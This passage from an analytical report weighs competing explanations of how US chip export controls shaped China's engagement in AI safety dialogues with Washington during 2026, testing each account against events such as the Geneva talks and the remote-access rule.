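Strict linkage, which predicts that talks stall after new controls and resume after relief, fits the evidence worst. Beijing went to Geneva a week after the US revoked licences for exports to Huawei, returned to talks in September 2026 without visible relief, and welcomed Trump three days after the remote-access rule. The main evidence for strict linkage is the second-hand report about Geneva. It could become more plausible if the November round turns out to be missing because of a protest over chips.

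The pressure account explains part of what happened in 2026. Daniel Remler told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", and that some leaders of Chinese labs had said they might never catch up. Beijing agreed to a dialogue soon afterwards, as advocates of pressure would expect. These advocates also expect China to offer limits on both sides' models, which it has not done publicly. Trump did not want such limits either, so their main prediction remains untested. The American lead may have mattered more in Washington than in Beijing. Kyle Chan said Trump's confidence in that lead gave him "more leeway" to approve AI discussions, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

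The confidence account fits September 2026 well. Talks recovered without any easing of the chip controls, Chinese suppliers were gaining market share, and officials stopped raising chips in the AI talks. It fits November less well, because two Chinese ministries objected strongly to the remote-access rule. Beijing may feel secure about chips it can make at home but not about computing power its companies rent abroad. This revision is plausible, but it was made after the fact. The trade truce and Mythos would also explain the September result, so the evidence for the confidence account is suggestive at best.

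Mistrust best explains the content of Chinese objections. It fits the dismissal of American warnings in Geneva, the hostile reception of Amodei's essay, and the fact that China is more comfortable with dangers described in its own technical guidance. The incident channel is evidence against the stronger claim that Beijing treats every American safety proposal as a trap. More importantly, much of the mistrust is older than the October 2022 rule. The controls gave suspicious officials a concrete grievance and probably made them more suspicious, but no available comparison shows by how much.

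The no-effect account fits the evidence best on attendance and general texts. China attended meetings at its usual rate after the US tightened controls, signed the Bletchley and Paris statements within weeks of major new rules, and kept protesting without giving up any known AI meeting. The account fits less well with what Chinese officials were willing to discuss, because export controls seem to have displaced AI risk for part of the Geneva talks. Zhipu's delay is the only clear case involving conduct, and one case is too little to judge any of the five accounts.
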